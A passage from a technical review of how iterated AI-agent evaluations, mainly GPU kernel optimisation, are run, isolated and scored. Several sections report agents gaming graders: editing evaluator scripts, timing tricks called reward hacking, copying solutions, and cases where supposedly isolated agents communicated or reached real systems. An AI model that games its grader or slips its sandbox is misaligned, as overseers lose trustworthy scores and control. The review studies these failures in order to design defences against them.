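where N is the number of kernels in the archive. The first term favours fast kernels, and the second favours kernels that few children have started from. Suppose the archive holds 20 kernels. The best one has a speedup of 10 and already has five children, so its priority is 1 + 0.7 × √(3.04/6) ≈ 1.50. A kernel with a speedup of 7 and no children gets 0.7 + 0.7 × √3.04 ≈ 1.92. The tree therefore tries the slower kernel next.

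Each method had 24 hours per problem, with the same model as the child agents. The controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When Qu and colleagues counted only as many of the controller's attempts as the tree had made, the controller was ahead on only 15 problems and behind on 23. If both methods were equally likely to win each problem, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so neither method was clearly better per attempt.

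The comparison is therefore weak evidence for letting a language model choose the parent. The tree waited for a whole batch of children to finish before it started the next, while the controller refilled each slot as soon as it was free. A coded tree that also refilled its slots might well have kept up with the controller. The tree was also handicapped because its children got no direction, and because after three children it dropped any kernel whose speedup was more than 0.15 below the best. Each method ran only once per problem, on an earlier version of the harness.

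Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits how far such a search scales more than the number of agents does. Early in the main run, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each request reserved its GPU while its code was still compiling. After a restart that moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, the same GPUs evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. More agents would probably have made the queue longer. The conclusion is plausible, but Qu and colleagues haven't tested it directly by varying the number of agents.

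### Merging several agents' changes

Luo and colleagues combine the strongest candidates from a round, whereas a keep-if-better rule would keep only the best one. A planner gets the current best kernel, its profiler results and the history of earlier runs, and proposes several directions. Several coders, all starting from that kernel, try these in parallel. A synthesizer then works out which changes in the strongest candidates helped and merges them into one kernel.

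Gains from separate changes don't always add up. Suppose a kernel takes 10 milliseconds, of which 4 are spent waiting for memory, and two coders each find a different way to cut 3 milliseconds of waiting, so each candidate takes 7. Adding the savings would predict 4 milliseconds for the merged kernel, but it can't go below 6 because there were only 4 milliseconds of waiting to cut. It could be slower than either candidate if both methods need the same scarce on-chip memory. A merged kernel therefore has to be checked and timed like any other candidate.

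In a 2026 contest for AI-written kernels, the workflow produced a kernel 1.71 times as fast as the baseline from FlashInfer, a library of hand-optimised kernels. The top entry in the contest's agent-assisted track was 1.68 times as fast. These results come from the whole workflow, including people who stepped in when the search stalled, so they don't show how much the merging contributed.

Agents can also merge solutions from an archive. For one CompoundingKernel problem, the leading kernel had a speedup of 32.08 when a child wrote an entirely new design that reached only 15.10. A keep-if-better rule would have discarded the new design, but the archive kept it, and it was faster than the leader for one class of input shapes. Another child soon combined the two, using the new design for those shapes and the old leader for the others, and reached 32.15. The gain was negligible, but 97% of the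 later kernels descend from this combination, and the best of them reached 42.86.

### A public baseline

Under the fourth rule, outsiders can take part in the loop. Eigen Labs launched ECDSA.Fail in May 2026 as a public challenge to improve one circuit for a quantum computer. The circuit adds points on the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses for its signatures, which is the step that takes the most resources when breaking those signatures with Shor's algorithm. The main score is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation, and lower is better. For example, using 10% fewer qubits but 5% more Toffoli gates lowers the score by 5.5%, because 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945.

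In *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), participants share a repository and a locked evaluator. When the evaluator accepts an improvement, its source code goes into the public record with its score, the contributor's name and the AI model used. Everyone else can then start from that code. In about eight weeks, more than a hundred participants produced over four hundred accepted improvements.

Participants don't have to adopt the newest version. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) reports that useful changes spread between teams that kept working on separate branches. The public record is therefore partly an archive, with each team acting as its own controller.

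A public baseline helps in finding a solution, because nobody has to rediscover what others have published, but it is much less useful for measuring an agent. An agent that joins in week seven starts from hundreds of improvements made by others, and it may add little because the easy gains have already been made. Ideas also come from outside the challenge. The teams adopted one important circuit design only after a researcher published a version adapted to this problem.

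### What the agent learns from earlier rounds

The feedback that comes with a solution can be anything from a single number to a full record of the search. In an invented example, the current kernel has a speedup of 1.25 on each of four matrix sizes. A candidate reaches 1.5 on three of them but only 0.6 on the largest. The score is the geometric mean, so the candidate gets 1.19 and the current kernel gets 1.25.

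| Feedback | What the agent might see | What it could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | 1.19, against 1.25 for the incumbent | Drop the change |
| Test-by-test results | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.6 | Use the candidate for three sizes and the incumbent for the fourth |
| Error message | For a version that crashes: the line that reads outside its memory | Correct that line |
| Profiler output | At the largest size, the data no longer fits in fast on-chip memory | Process the data in smaller blocks |
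| Written history | An earlier attempt with smaller blocks slowed down the other sizes | Use smaller blocks only for the largest size |

An agent given only the score would discard the candidate, but one given the result of each test could combine the two kernels and score 1.43. The successful merger at 32.15 in CompoundingKernel combined kernels in this way, and the archive there stores a separate time for every input shape. With more detailed feedback, the agent also learns more about the tests, which makes it easier to fit the solution to them.

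Luo and colleagues' agents used a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, to study each group of inputs separately. This led them to add a special path for very short inputs to one of their kernels. CompoundingKernel's children could also use a profiler, but did so for fewer than 2% of the kernels they scored. They still reached the top of the leaderboards, so a profiler isn't essential when timings for every shape are available. Neither system was run both with and without profiling, so we don't know how much it helps.

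The engineering benchmark EngDesign returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log of the simulation. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) built its 101 tasks from real design problems, such as a controller for a chemical tank. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 passed 34% on average, the best result of the 12 models tested. Over ten iterations, its pass rate rose to nearly 60%. Part of that rise would come from having ten chances, even without feedback, so a fair test would compare it with ten independent attempts.

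No model solved any of the five analog circuit tasks at the first attempt, and o3 still failed them after ten iterations. The scoring gives partial credit, so o3 had something to improve on. A simulation log can show that an amplifier's gain is too low, but the model has to know which part of the circuit to change and how the change will affect the other requirements. Five tasks are too few to say more about what went wrong.

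### Does a record of past attempts help?

*OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that see their earlier solutions, scores and errors with agents that start every attempt afresh. It uses 20 machine-learning tasks and 10 NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. NP-hard means that no known method solves large cases both exactly and quickly.

The history helped on the machine-learning tasks. The benefit was clearest for GPT-4o, which after 20 steps did better with its history on 18 tasks and worse on two. The ten models in the group that includes the commercial ones did better with their history in 138 of 200 such comparisons, and each did so in more than half of its own. Small models gained nothing. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did better with its history on 8 of 20 tasks after five steps, 7 after ten and 6 after twenty,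 so a longer record may have hurt its performance. The agents' feedback came from the same test data as their final scores, so remembering past scores may have helped partly by letting agents fit the test.

On the NP-hard problems, GPT-4o won four comparisons and lost six. Li and colleagues think the feedback is the reason. A validation score shows whether a change helped, while a message such as "Node visited twice" identifies a fault without showing how to repair the route. GPT-4o often discarded its route and began again. The agents also had to write out each route directly, without using code to search for one, so the result may not carry over to agents that can program. The models are also old, and ten problems are too few to distinguish a small benefit from none.

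Once an agent has made dozens of attempts, the full record may no longer fit in its input. Tam and colleagues compared ways to shorten this record. They gave three OpenAI models 100 rounds on each of 10 Kaggle contests and 50 rounds on each of 50 kernel problems, with at most 32,000 tokens of input per round. The baseline drops the oldest attempts. *Folding* replaces every attempt with a short digest, and the agent can reopen the full version of any of them. *Compaction* merges older attempts into one running summary.

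The agents also wrote down general lessons, which Tam and colleagues call skills. A separate step picked the relevant ones for each round. The baseline kept every lesson. The alternatives were to delete any lesson that went unused for five rounds, to merge lessons with similar wording, or to promote successful lessons to rules that the agent saw in every round.

| Change to the baseline | Average effect | Range over six settings |
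|---|---|---|
| Folding of past attempts | +8.6% | +1.6% to +19.2% |
| Compaction of past attempts | +0.3% | −1.7% to +1.9% |
| Deletion of unused lessons | +4.1% | +1.0% to +6.8% |
| Promotion of lessons to rules | +3.0% | +1.0% to +6.0% |
| Merging of similar lessons | +2.2% | +0.7% to +4.5% |

Folding was the best method in all six settings, each of which pairs one model with one of the two benchmarks. This is unlikely to be luck. Compaction performed about the same as forgetting, probably because each new summary overwrites the last, so the details of individual experiments fade and the agent cannot look them up. The gains from handling lessons differently are smaller, and the ranking of the three methods is less certain.

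The limit of 32,000 tokens is small for current models. With a larger limit, fewer attempts would drop out and folding would probably matter less. The scores are selection scores, because each is the best that a run reached on the grader that supplied its feedback.

A record can help only if the agent consults it. The smallest of the three models, gpt-oss-120b, used between six and seven lessons per attempt, while gpt-6-sol used about one every two attempts and did much better. CompoundingKernel's agents also rarely used reference material. About 14% of child agents opened an optional guide to writing kernels at the start, but that share soon fell below 2%. In a separate test, Qu and colleagues required agents to read the guide and a public wiki, and found no measurable benefit, with final speedups about 2% lower.

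Failed attempts are easy to lose, because neither an incumbent nor a public baseline contains them. In June 2026, participants in a six-day contest tried to make Google's Gemma 4 E4B model run as fast as possible on one GPU. One of them, chiku-inu, published an account with far more failed ideas than successful ones, which could spare the next team from repeating those experiments. But a wrong entry can discourage later agents from retrying a good idea. For example, an agent might blame a good change for an unrelated bug, as Luo and colleagues observed, and record the change as a dead end.

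### Early choices constrain later ones

Each round builds on earlier ones, so two runs from the same starting point can end with very different results. In an earlier experiment by Prime Intellect, Claude and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) worked in the same harness. By the time of a planned handover, Claude was far ahead, with a more useful set of accepted changes. Later runs began from both agents' previous states and ideas, so they could not be treated as fresh measurements of either agent. The gap at the handover also combines the difference between the models with the luck of their early choices, and separating the two requires several runs per model from the same starting point.

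CompoundingKernel's archive records each kernel's parent, so it is possible to trace how later kernels built on earlier ones. For one of the 235 problems, the search had reached a speedup of 9.71 when the controller requested a child kernel that rewrote the attention step with the GPU's newest instructions. That child reached only 1.52. The next child corrected the kernel's excessive use of registers (the small stores of data closest to the processor's arithmetic units) and reached 7.10. A third moved the new attention step into what was by then the best kernel, at 12.93, and reached 13.97. The search eventually reached 27.36, and 93% of the kernels in that run descend from the one at 1.52.

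The search might have succeeded without the detour. The best kernel outside that line reached 24.87, only about 9% below the winner, even though just 7% of the kernels in the run belonged to other lines. That kernel's line might have won if the controller had put more effort into it. The record shows which early choice the search built on, but not how the alternatives would have turned out.

For 75 of the 235 problems (32%), the final best kernel descends from a parent that was more than 10% slower than the best kernel at the time. For the other 160, no parent on the path was that much slower, so a loop that keeps only the best kernel so far might have found many of the same kernels with less bookkeeping.

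Later kernels also inherit faults. In the same run, an early kernel on the winning path chose between versions of its code by timing them during its first use. Qu and colleagues later banned this as a form of reward hacking, but by then about 150 steps of the path had relied on it. A child kernel removed the timing and ran 6% slower, though the search soon recovered the lost speed. A flaw in an incumbent can spread the same way, but an archive that records ancestry at least shows which descendants need checking.

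Redirecting a stalled search can break its dependence on early choices. Luo and colleagues did this by hand, because their agents kept making small adjustments after progress had stopped. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave the job to a second agent. They argue that a fixed search procedure gets stuck repeating the same pattern, while an agent gets stuck on outdated assumptions in its growing notes. Their second agent periodically reads the whole record and rewrites the search procedure or the first agent's instructions, but doesn't propose solutions itself. The way of searching therefore also passes from one round to the next, and can change between rounds. On two benchmarks of agent and reasoning tasks, this method scored 26% higher in relative terms than the strongest competing method.

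### Dividing the credit

When several agents contribute to one solution, an evaluator may want to know how much each added. Suppose agent A cuts a kernel's running time from 100 to 60 milliseconds, and agent B then cuts it to 50. The hardware can't run the kernel in less than 45 milliseconds.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds saved | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Speedup over the previous version | 1.67 | 1.20 | 74% |
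| Reduction of the time above the limit | 55 to 15 ms (3.67 times) | 15 to 5 ms (3 times) | 54% |
| Gain in SOL-ExecBench score | 0.50 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.92 | 69% |

In milliseconds, A did four times as much as B. Speedups multiply (1.67 × 1.20 = 2.00), so their shares have to be calculated from logarithms: ln 1.67 / ln 2 ≈ 0.74. The third row counts only the time that anyone could still remove. A left 27% of the excess it started from, and B left 33%, so the two contributions look almost equal. The last row uses SOL-ExecBench's own score, which is

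score = (baseline − limit) / ((time − limit) + (baseline − limit))

With a baseline of 100 milliseconds, A's kernel scores 55 / (15 + 55) ≈ 0.79 and B's scores 55 / (5 + 55) ≈ 0.92.

Each measure suits a different purpose. Someone who pays for computing time cares about the milliseconds. Someone who wants to know which agent is better at difficult optimisation might prefer the measure in the third row, because savings usually get harder to find near the limit. In CompoundingKernel, the first 2% of the kernels evaluated produced 81% of the total gain in score, so credit by milliseconds or by score would go mostly to the earliest agents.

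All four measures also depend on the order of the changes. Suppose B's change would cut the running time by a sixth on any version of the kernel. If B had gone first, it would have saved 16.7 milliseconds, from 100 to 83.3, and A would have saved the remaining 33.3. One way to remove this effect is to average each saving over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. Here, the averages are 36.7 milliseconds for A and 13.3 for B. If B's change works only on top of A's, they are 45 and 5.

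Calculating this requires building and timing versions that the run never produced, such as the original kernel with only B's change. Two changes make four combinations, but the 20 changes from Karpathy's autoresearch run would make 2²⁰, or more than a million. Removing changes one at a time from the final version, as Prime Intellect did, would take only 20 extra tests, but it misjudges changes that can replace each other. If either of two changes would be enough alone, removing just one makes no difference, so both appear worthless.

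Some harnesses have to assign credit while the search is still running. AGENTGA more often chooses the kinds of instruction that produced the largest improvements from parent to child. This rule would have penalised the rewrite that ran at 1.52, although most of the later work built on it. CompoundingKernel's controller also has access to the results of a kernel's descendants. This corrects for the problem but introduces another bias, because a kernel that the controller favours gets more descendants and so more chances of a good one.

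Even a complete family tree can miss contributions. CompoundingKernel records one parent per kernel, but a child may also copy code from other kernels in the archive, and the tree doesn't record those sources. ECDSA.Fail names the contributor and the AI model for every accepted improvement, but *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* cautions that this record doesn't isolate the advantage, if any, of using agents, because people and agents worked on the circuits together.

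## What has to be isolated, and from what?

Each round gives the agent a solution to start from, a score and perhaps a record of earlier attempts. If anything else reaches the agent, the score can change without the solution getting better or worse. Iterated evaluations need five boundaries to prevent this.

| Boundary | What it protects | Usual means | What a failure does to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
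| Agent from evaluator | The meaning of the score | Separate process or container, read-only files | The score rises although the solution is no better |
| Agent from held-out tests | The check on overfitting | Tests on another machine or in files the agent can't read | The held-out score rises too, so the inflation looks smaller than it is |
| Agent from agent | The independence of runs | One container and one fresh workspace per run | The runs resemble each other, so their average looks more certain than it is |
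| One timed run from another | The running times | Exclusive use of the chip, fresh processes | Times get longer by varying amounts, so the slower candidate may win |
| The whole test from the outside world | Outsiders, and the claim that the agent did the work itself | No network access, or access to a few permitted services | Copied answers count as skill |

### The evaluator and the held-out tests

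Autoresearch protects its evaluator only by telling the agent not to change it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two stronger protections on three machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images. Each episode began with a fresh copy of the workspace. With the evaluator lock, a clean copy of the evaluator outside the workspace calculates the score, so the agent's edits to its own copy don't affect the score. The data lock stops the training program from reading the test data.

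When neither the evaluator nor the test data was locked, scripted attacks on both succeeded in all 120 episodes for each of two models. Each lock stopped every attack on the target it protected but none on the other target, so an evaluation needs both. If a model has trained on the test answers, an untouched evaluator will still calculate its score correctly, but that score no longer measures how well the model handles new data.

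Atinafu and Cohen also ran unscripted agents, which they asked only to improve the metric. These agents tried to change the evaluator in half of the episodes and never opened the test data. This rate is weak evidence about current agents, because the models were small and old (TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5) and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt. Each model ran in two agent set-ups and had an overall rate of 0.5, which would also result if one set-up edited the script every time and the other never did.

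With these agents, the evaluator lock made a typical episode 25% to 31% longer, partly because of the extra checks. In an evaluation with a fixed time limit, that would mean 20% to 24% fewer rounds. When the agent made no changes, both locks together made an episode only about 2% longer.

Kernel evaluations can also separate optimising from testing. *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system that optimises kernels for Intel GPUs, uses a standalone benchmarking program to do all the running, timing and checking. The program applies the same procedure to the original and the optimised kernel, and other people can reproduce the results without the optimiser.

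In an iterated evaluation, even a brief leak can have lasting effects. If an agent sees some test answers in round 5 and writes them in its notes, it still has them in round 6. Closing the leak does not remove the answers from the notes, so the run has to go back to a state from before the leak.

### Timed runs on one machine

Two programs that share a chip compete for its memory and computing units, so both usually take longer. If a reference kernel takes 6 milliseconds alone and a candidate takes 4, the speedup is 1.50. Another job on the chip might make whatever runs beside it take 50% longer. The measured speedup then falls to 1.00 if the job overlaps only with the candidate, which now takes 6 milliseconds, and rises to 2.25 if it overlaps only with the reference, which now takes 9.

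In *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), which compares programming languages for GPUs, an unrelated job made one measurement about 100 times too large, at 4.455 milliseconds instead of 0.044, yet the result still looked plausible. The paper's harness now will not run if another process is using much of the GPU's memory.

*KREX* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replayed kernel benchmarks with eight jobs per GPU and no protection against interference. Measured times were 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as when each job ran alone. In one agent's run, the best candidate took 49.0 microseconds alone and the second-best took 50.3. With sharing, they measured 53.9 and 49.3, so a keep-if-better loop would have kept the slower kernel. Sharing reversed six of the ten pairwise comparisons among the candidates, while a repeat without sharing reproduced the original order.

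Contention tends to make kernel times longer, by an amount that depends on what else is running. Timing each kernel more often doesn't solve this, because repetition only averages out errors that go in both directions.

Giving each agent its own GPU solves the problem but wastes most of the hardware. In one session that Feng and colleagues profiled, the GPU was active only 3.4% of the time, because the language model's reasoning and other work that needs no GPU took up most of the session. Reserving the GPU for one benchmark command at a time is less wasteful, but the timed part was still only 8.5% of a typical command. CompoundingKernel at first lost GPU time in the same way.

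KREX reserves the GPU only for the timed part of each command. It blocks new work from other jobs, waits for their earlier work to finish, and pauses their activity on the CPU, which could otherwise delay the kernel's launch. On Nvidia H20 GPUs, KREX ran 3.4 times as many commands per minute as a system that reserved the GPU for each whole command. For kernels longer than a millisecond, 95% of measured times were at most 2.5% above the time without sharing. That limit was 0.9% when the measurement was simply repeated without sharing, and 154% when jobs shared the GPU without protection.

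But isolation doesn't remove all timing noise. For kernels shorter than 0.1 milliseconds, the figure was 12% even for the repeat without sharing, so a small measured gain on such a kernel may be noise.

Someone also has to mark which part of the program is timed. In KREX, this can be the agent or the author of a script that the agent can't change. The script is safer for an evaluation, because otherwise the agent controls part of its own measurement.

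### The outside world

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, contains the agents it evaluates. The agent's code runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to other systems. The institute's evaluation software, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. Each test can also have its own set of files, according to the *Sandboxing* page of the Inspect documentation.

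AISI distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits the tools a model can use, host isolation protects the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls which other systems the model can reach. A test can be strict on one and lax on another. For example, an agent might be unable to damage its host but still able to download a finished solution.

The right level of protection depends on the risk. Containers are easy to start but share the host's operating system. Virtual machines run their own, and AISI provides them for high-risk evaluations. AISI currently worries most that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, but it is also preparing for agents that try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

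An agent that optimises kernels poses less danger to outsiders than one that practises hacking, but network access can still affect its score. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, from *grader gaming*, a form of reward hacking. Contamination led to a successful solution in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs. Grader gaming led to one in at least 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on an internal security benchmark.

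Rates below 1% hardly affect the average of a test with one attempt per task. They matter much more in a loop, because the keep-if-better rule preserves any candidate with a higher score, however the agent obtained it. Suppose each round has a 0.3% chance of producing a copied solution that beats the incumbent. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance of at least one such solution is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. At 4.8% per round, it would be over 99%. The true rate per round will vary with the task and the agent.

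### CANN Bench

Huawei's *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes its defences in the specification. It tests kernels for the company's Ascend AI chips on 53 operations, from simple functions to complex attention kernels. For each operation, a submission gets 20 points for compiling, up to 30 for correct outputs and up to 50 for speed, with the full 50 for reaching the hardware limit in every test case. The speed score uses the same formula as SOL-ExecBench, so a kernel that only matches the baseline gets half of the speed points.

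The specification covers five classes of fault.

| Class of fault | Principle of the defence |
|---|---|
| An existing library does the work instead of the submitted kernel | The evaluator has to be able to trace the measured work to the submitted kernel, which may still use ordinary low-level building blocks |
| The work happens on the main processor instead of the Ascend chip | A kernel gets speed points only if the evaluator can observe it running on the chip |
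| The program returns stored or memorised outputs | Hidden cases, separate checks for each case and fresh processes reward only kernels that work in general |
| The program returns something that looks like a result but has not been computed | The evaluator accepts only complete outputs with the expected structure |
| The program interferes with the timing | The evaluator controls the measurement and rejects a run if it can no longer trust the timing |

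Stored outputs mainly affect the isolation of the held-out tests, and the other four faults affect the isolation of the evaluator. The specification covers only finished kernels, so whoever runs the agent still has to prevent it from looking up solutions or exchanging code with other agents while it works.

Each operation has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones, and the leaderboard score counts all 100. A kernel that reaches the hardware limit on every public case but fails every hidden one would score 100 on the public cases alone, but only 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 36 on the full set. A correct kernel that matches the baseline would score 75 on both, so including the hidden cases reverses the ranking. When Gao and colleagues published the benchmark, however, the leaderboard was not yet open, and people running the tests themselves had only the public cases.

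A kernel that appears to be faster than the hardware limit goes to review, because either the timing or the calculated limit may be wrong. This check misses smaller errors. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 40, a kernel that really takes 90 should get a speed score of 60/(50 + 60) ≈ 0.55. If faulty timing gives 50 microseconds, the score rises to 60/(10 + 60) ≈ 0.86 without triggering a review.

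Some defences are optional. The evaluator can repeat the correctness test with new inputs, but the default leaderboard process doesn't do this. Preventing the silent use of preinstalled kernels requires a specially configured machine. Two groups could therefore run the same benchmark with different protections, so they need to report their settings with their scores.

Strict rules can also penalise honest work. CANN Bench restricts kernels that use several parallel work queues, because the evaluator can't yet observe all the queues reliably. It also requires people to review submissions that contain precompiled code.

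The defences cover a wide range of faults. Atinafu and Cohen tested their locks with deliberate attacks, but Gao and colleagues don't report doing the same with these defences. They leave out what triggers each check, but this offers limited protection because the harness is open source.

### Sharing by design and by accident

An iterated evaluation can't isolate everything, because agents have to build on earlier work. In CATArena and CompoundingKernel, for example, agents share code by design. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, but in some cases it lets them communicate with other agents and delegate work to them.

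An evaluation can allow only the intended sharing between rounds by starting each round in a fresh workspace and copying in only the items on a fixed list, such as the incumbent's source code, its scores and the agent's notes. This prevents caches and running processes from carrying anything over by accident. The notes can still contain a leaked answer, so the held-out tests need separate protection.

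Sharing also affects how much we can learn from the results. The scores of ten agents working separately are ten independent measurements, but if the agents all find the same page of hints, a good or bad hint will raise or lower all ten scores together.

Suppose the scores of n runs each have variance σ², and every pair of runs has correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

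The average of m independent runs has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten runs with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information about the average as 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent runs.

| Correlation between runs | Effective size of 10 runs | Effective size of 100 runs |
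|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More runs help little if they are all connected. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size can never exceed two.

Connected runs also give more similar results, so the usual error bars shrink and make the problem worse instead of revealing it. Suppose speedups have a standard deviation of 0.20 across independent runs. For ten runs with a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error of the average is 0.20 × √0.55 ≈ 0.148, but the standard deviation within the group will be about 0.20 × √0.5 ≈ 0.141. Someone who assumes independence will divide this by √10 and report a standard error of about 0.045, less than a third of the true value.

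Estimating the correlation between runs in a group requires several groups with no contact between them. A single group isn't enough, because whatever its runs share raises or lowers all their results together.

When agents share work by design, the whole group should count as one run. Ten agents with a common archive produce one result, and finding out how much of it was luck requires another run that starts with an empty archive. By this standard, ECDSA.Fail is a single run with more than a hundred participants.

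When sharing is accidental, evaluators don't know to count this way. The average may also be wrong, because agents that pick up ideas from others may do better than they would alone. The formula for effective sample size corrects the uncertainty but not this bias.

### Isolation that nobody has checked

Two reports from 2026 show that isolation can fail without the evaluators noticing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another during an OpenAI evaluation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that misconfigured tests allowed Claude models to reach the real systems of three organisations.

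In the Anthropic case, the models were told they had no internet access, and neither the company nor its testing partner knew that they did. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in July, when it reviewed about 141,000 past runs. A statement that agents had no internet access or couldn't communicate is therefore evidence only of what the evaluators intended, unless they also report how they checked.

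Both cases involved security tests, where the task is to break into systems, so we can't infer from them how often isolation fails when agents optimise kernels or train small models. But a kernel evaluation could have the same kind of configuration error, and someone looking only at the scores might not notice it.

Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. To check the other boundaries, evaluators can confirm after a run that the evaluator's files are unchanged, time the same kernel on an idle machine and a busy one, and search the logs for contact between agents. A search can miss violations, so Hamin and Edelman give their cheating rates only as lower bounds.

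## How is a solution scored by running it on hardware?

To score a kernel, an evaluator checks its output, measures its running time, which may be only a few microseconds, and compares that time with another. Even when the evaluator is well isolated, the choices made at each step can change the score by more than the agents' improvements do.

### From source code to a speedup

A typical evaluator scores one kernel like this:

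1. It compiles the code. A kernel that doesn't compile gets no score.
2. It runs the reference and the candidate on the same inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance.
3. It runs the candidate a few times without recording anything, because the first runs include one-off work such as loading code.
4. It runs the candidate many more times and records how long each run takes.
5. It takes the median of those times.
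6. It divides the reference's median time by the candidate's, which gives the speedup.
7. It combines the speedups on different tasks, usually with a geometric mean.

Using the median runtime keeps an occasional interrupted run from distorting the score. Suppose five runs take 4.0, 4.0, 4.1, 4.0 and 8.9 milliseconds, and the reference takes 6.0. The median is 4.0, for a speedup of 1.50. The 8.9 millisecond run raises the mean to 5.0, which would lower the speedup to 1.20.

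Benchmarks differ in how they time solutions. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses medians. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean of 10 timed runs after 3 warm-up runs. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) averages three trials, each with 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed ones. Its harness empties the chip's cache before every timed run, since data left over from the previous run would make a kernel look faster than it is in normal use. It also locks the chip's clock at 1,500 MHz so that heat and power limits affect the times less.

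### Checking the output

Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. A faster kernel often changes the order, which is why evaluators don't demand identical outputs. The usual rule accepts an output value x if

|x − x_ref| ≤ a + r × |x_ref|

where x_ref is the reference's value. Zhang and colleagues set both a and r to 0.001 for 32-bit numbers. If the reference gives 2.0, the candidate may be off by 0.003.

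Rounding errors accumulate in long sums, so Budanaz and colleagues permit more error for them. The limit for a sum of ℓ terms grows in proportion to √ℓ rather than ℓ, because independent rounding errors partly cancel. A sum of 10,000 terms is therefore allowed 100 times the error allowed for a single term. A second check limits the total error over the whole output, which could otherwise grow large even when every individual value passes.

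A kernel can pass such a test and still be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a kernel that an earlier benchmark had graded as correct, even though its threads read shared memory without waiting for each other. *RESOLVE* (2026) looks for faults in kernels that have already passed a tolerance test. It runs a kernel several times on the same input and compares the complete contents of memory after each run. Any difference must come from the kernel. *KernelGenBench* (2026) checks whether the submitted kernel did the work. It replaces the kernel with an empty function and runs the program again. If the output stays the same, something other than the kernel produced it.

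A check that uses only a few random inputs can miss rare errors. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes work for the 2026 FlashInfer contest for AI-written kernels. One of the kernels picks the highest-scoring pages from a language model's stored context, and rounding can swap two pages with nearly equal scores. The kernel passed the standard check, which uses three random inputs per test case, but after submission it failed two of the contest's 128 cases for that operation. Under the contest's rules, one failed case reduces the score for the whole operation to zero.

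The team then replayed one of the two cases 200 times and found three errors. At that error rate of 1.5%, a kernel has about a 96% chance (0.985³) of passing three trials and a 22% chance of passing 100. Running 100 trials on every candidate would have made the search too slow, so Shui and colleagues now do so only in the final check of suspicious cases.

### Combining speedups

Suppose a candidate achieves speedups of 4, 1 and 0.5 on three tasks. The arithmetic mean is 5.5/3 ≈ 1.83. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, (4 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

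The arithmetic mean gives contradictory results if the two programs are swapped. Measured against the candidate, the reference has speedups of 0.25, 1 and 2, with an arithmetic mean of 1.08, so each program would be faster than the other on average. The geometric mean becomes 0.79, the reciprocal of 1.26.

A geometric mean above 1 doesn't guarantee that the whole set of tasks runs faster, though. If the reference takes 4, 10 and 50 milliseconds on the three tasks, the candidate in the example takes 1, 10 and 100, so the total rises from 64 to 111 milliseconds. Someone who runs all three tasks equally often would be better off with the reference.

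Failed tasks cause another problem because an incorrect kernel has no speedup. If the candidate had failed the third task and the evaluator had left it out, the geometric mean would have risen to 2.0. Budanaz and colleagues therefore report the success rate next to the speedup, and they compare two agents' speed only on kernels that both solved. Lin and colleagues count a failed task as zero.

### How the reference decides the result

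A speedup is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the solution, so its meaning depends on the reference. *KernelBench* (2025), an early and widely used benchmark, has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks. Models try to write faster versions, and the original PyTorch code is the reference.

Zhang and colleagues found that this reference was unrealistically slow. Recent Nvidia chips have a mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs of a matrix multiplication to fewer digits and uses much faster circuits. PyTorch users can switch it on with one line, but the standard KernelBench reference runs without it. A model could therefore get a large speedup by calling Nvidia's matrix library with TF32 on. With TF32 on, the reference also ran more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks.

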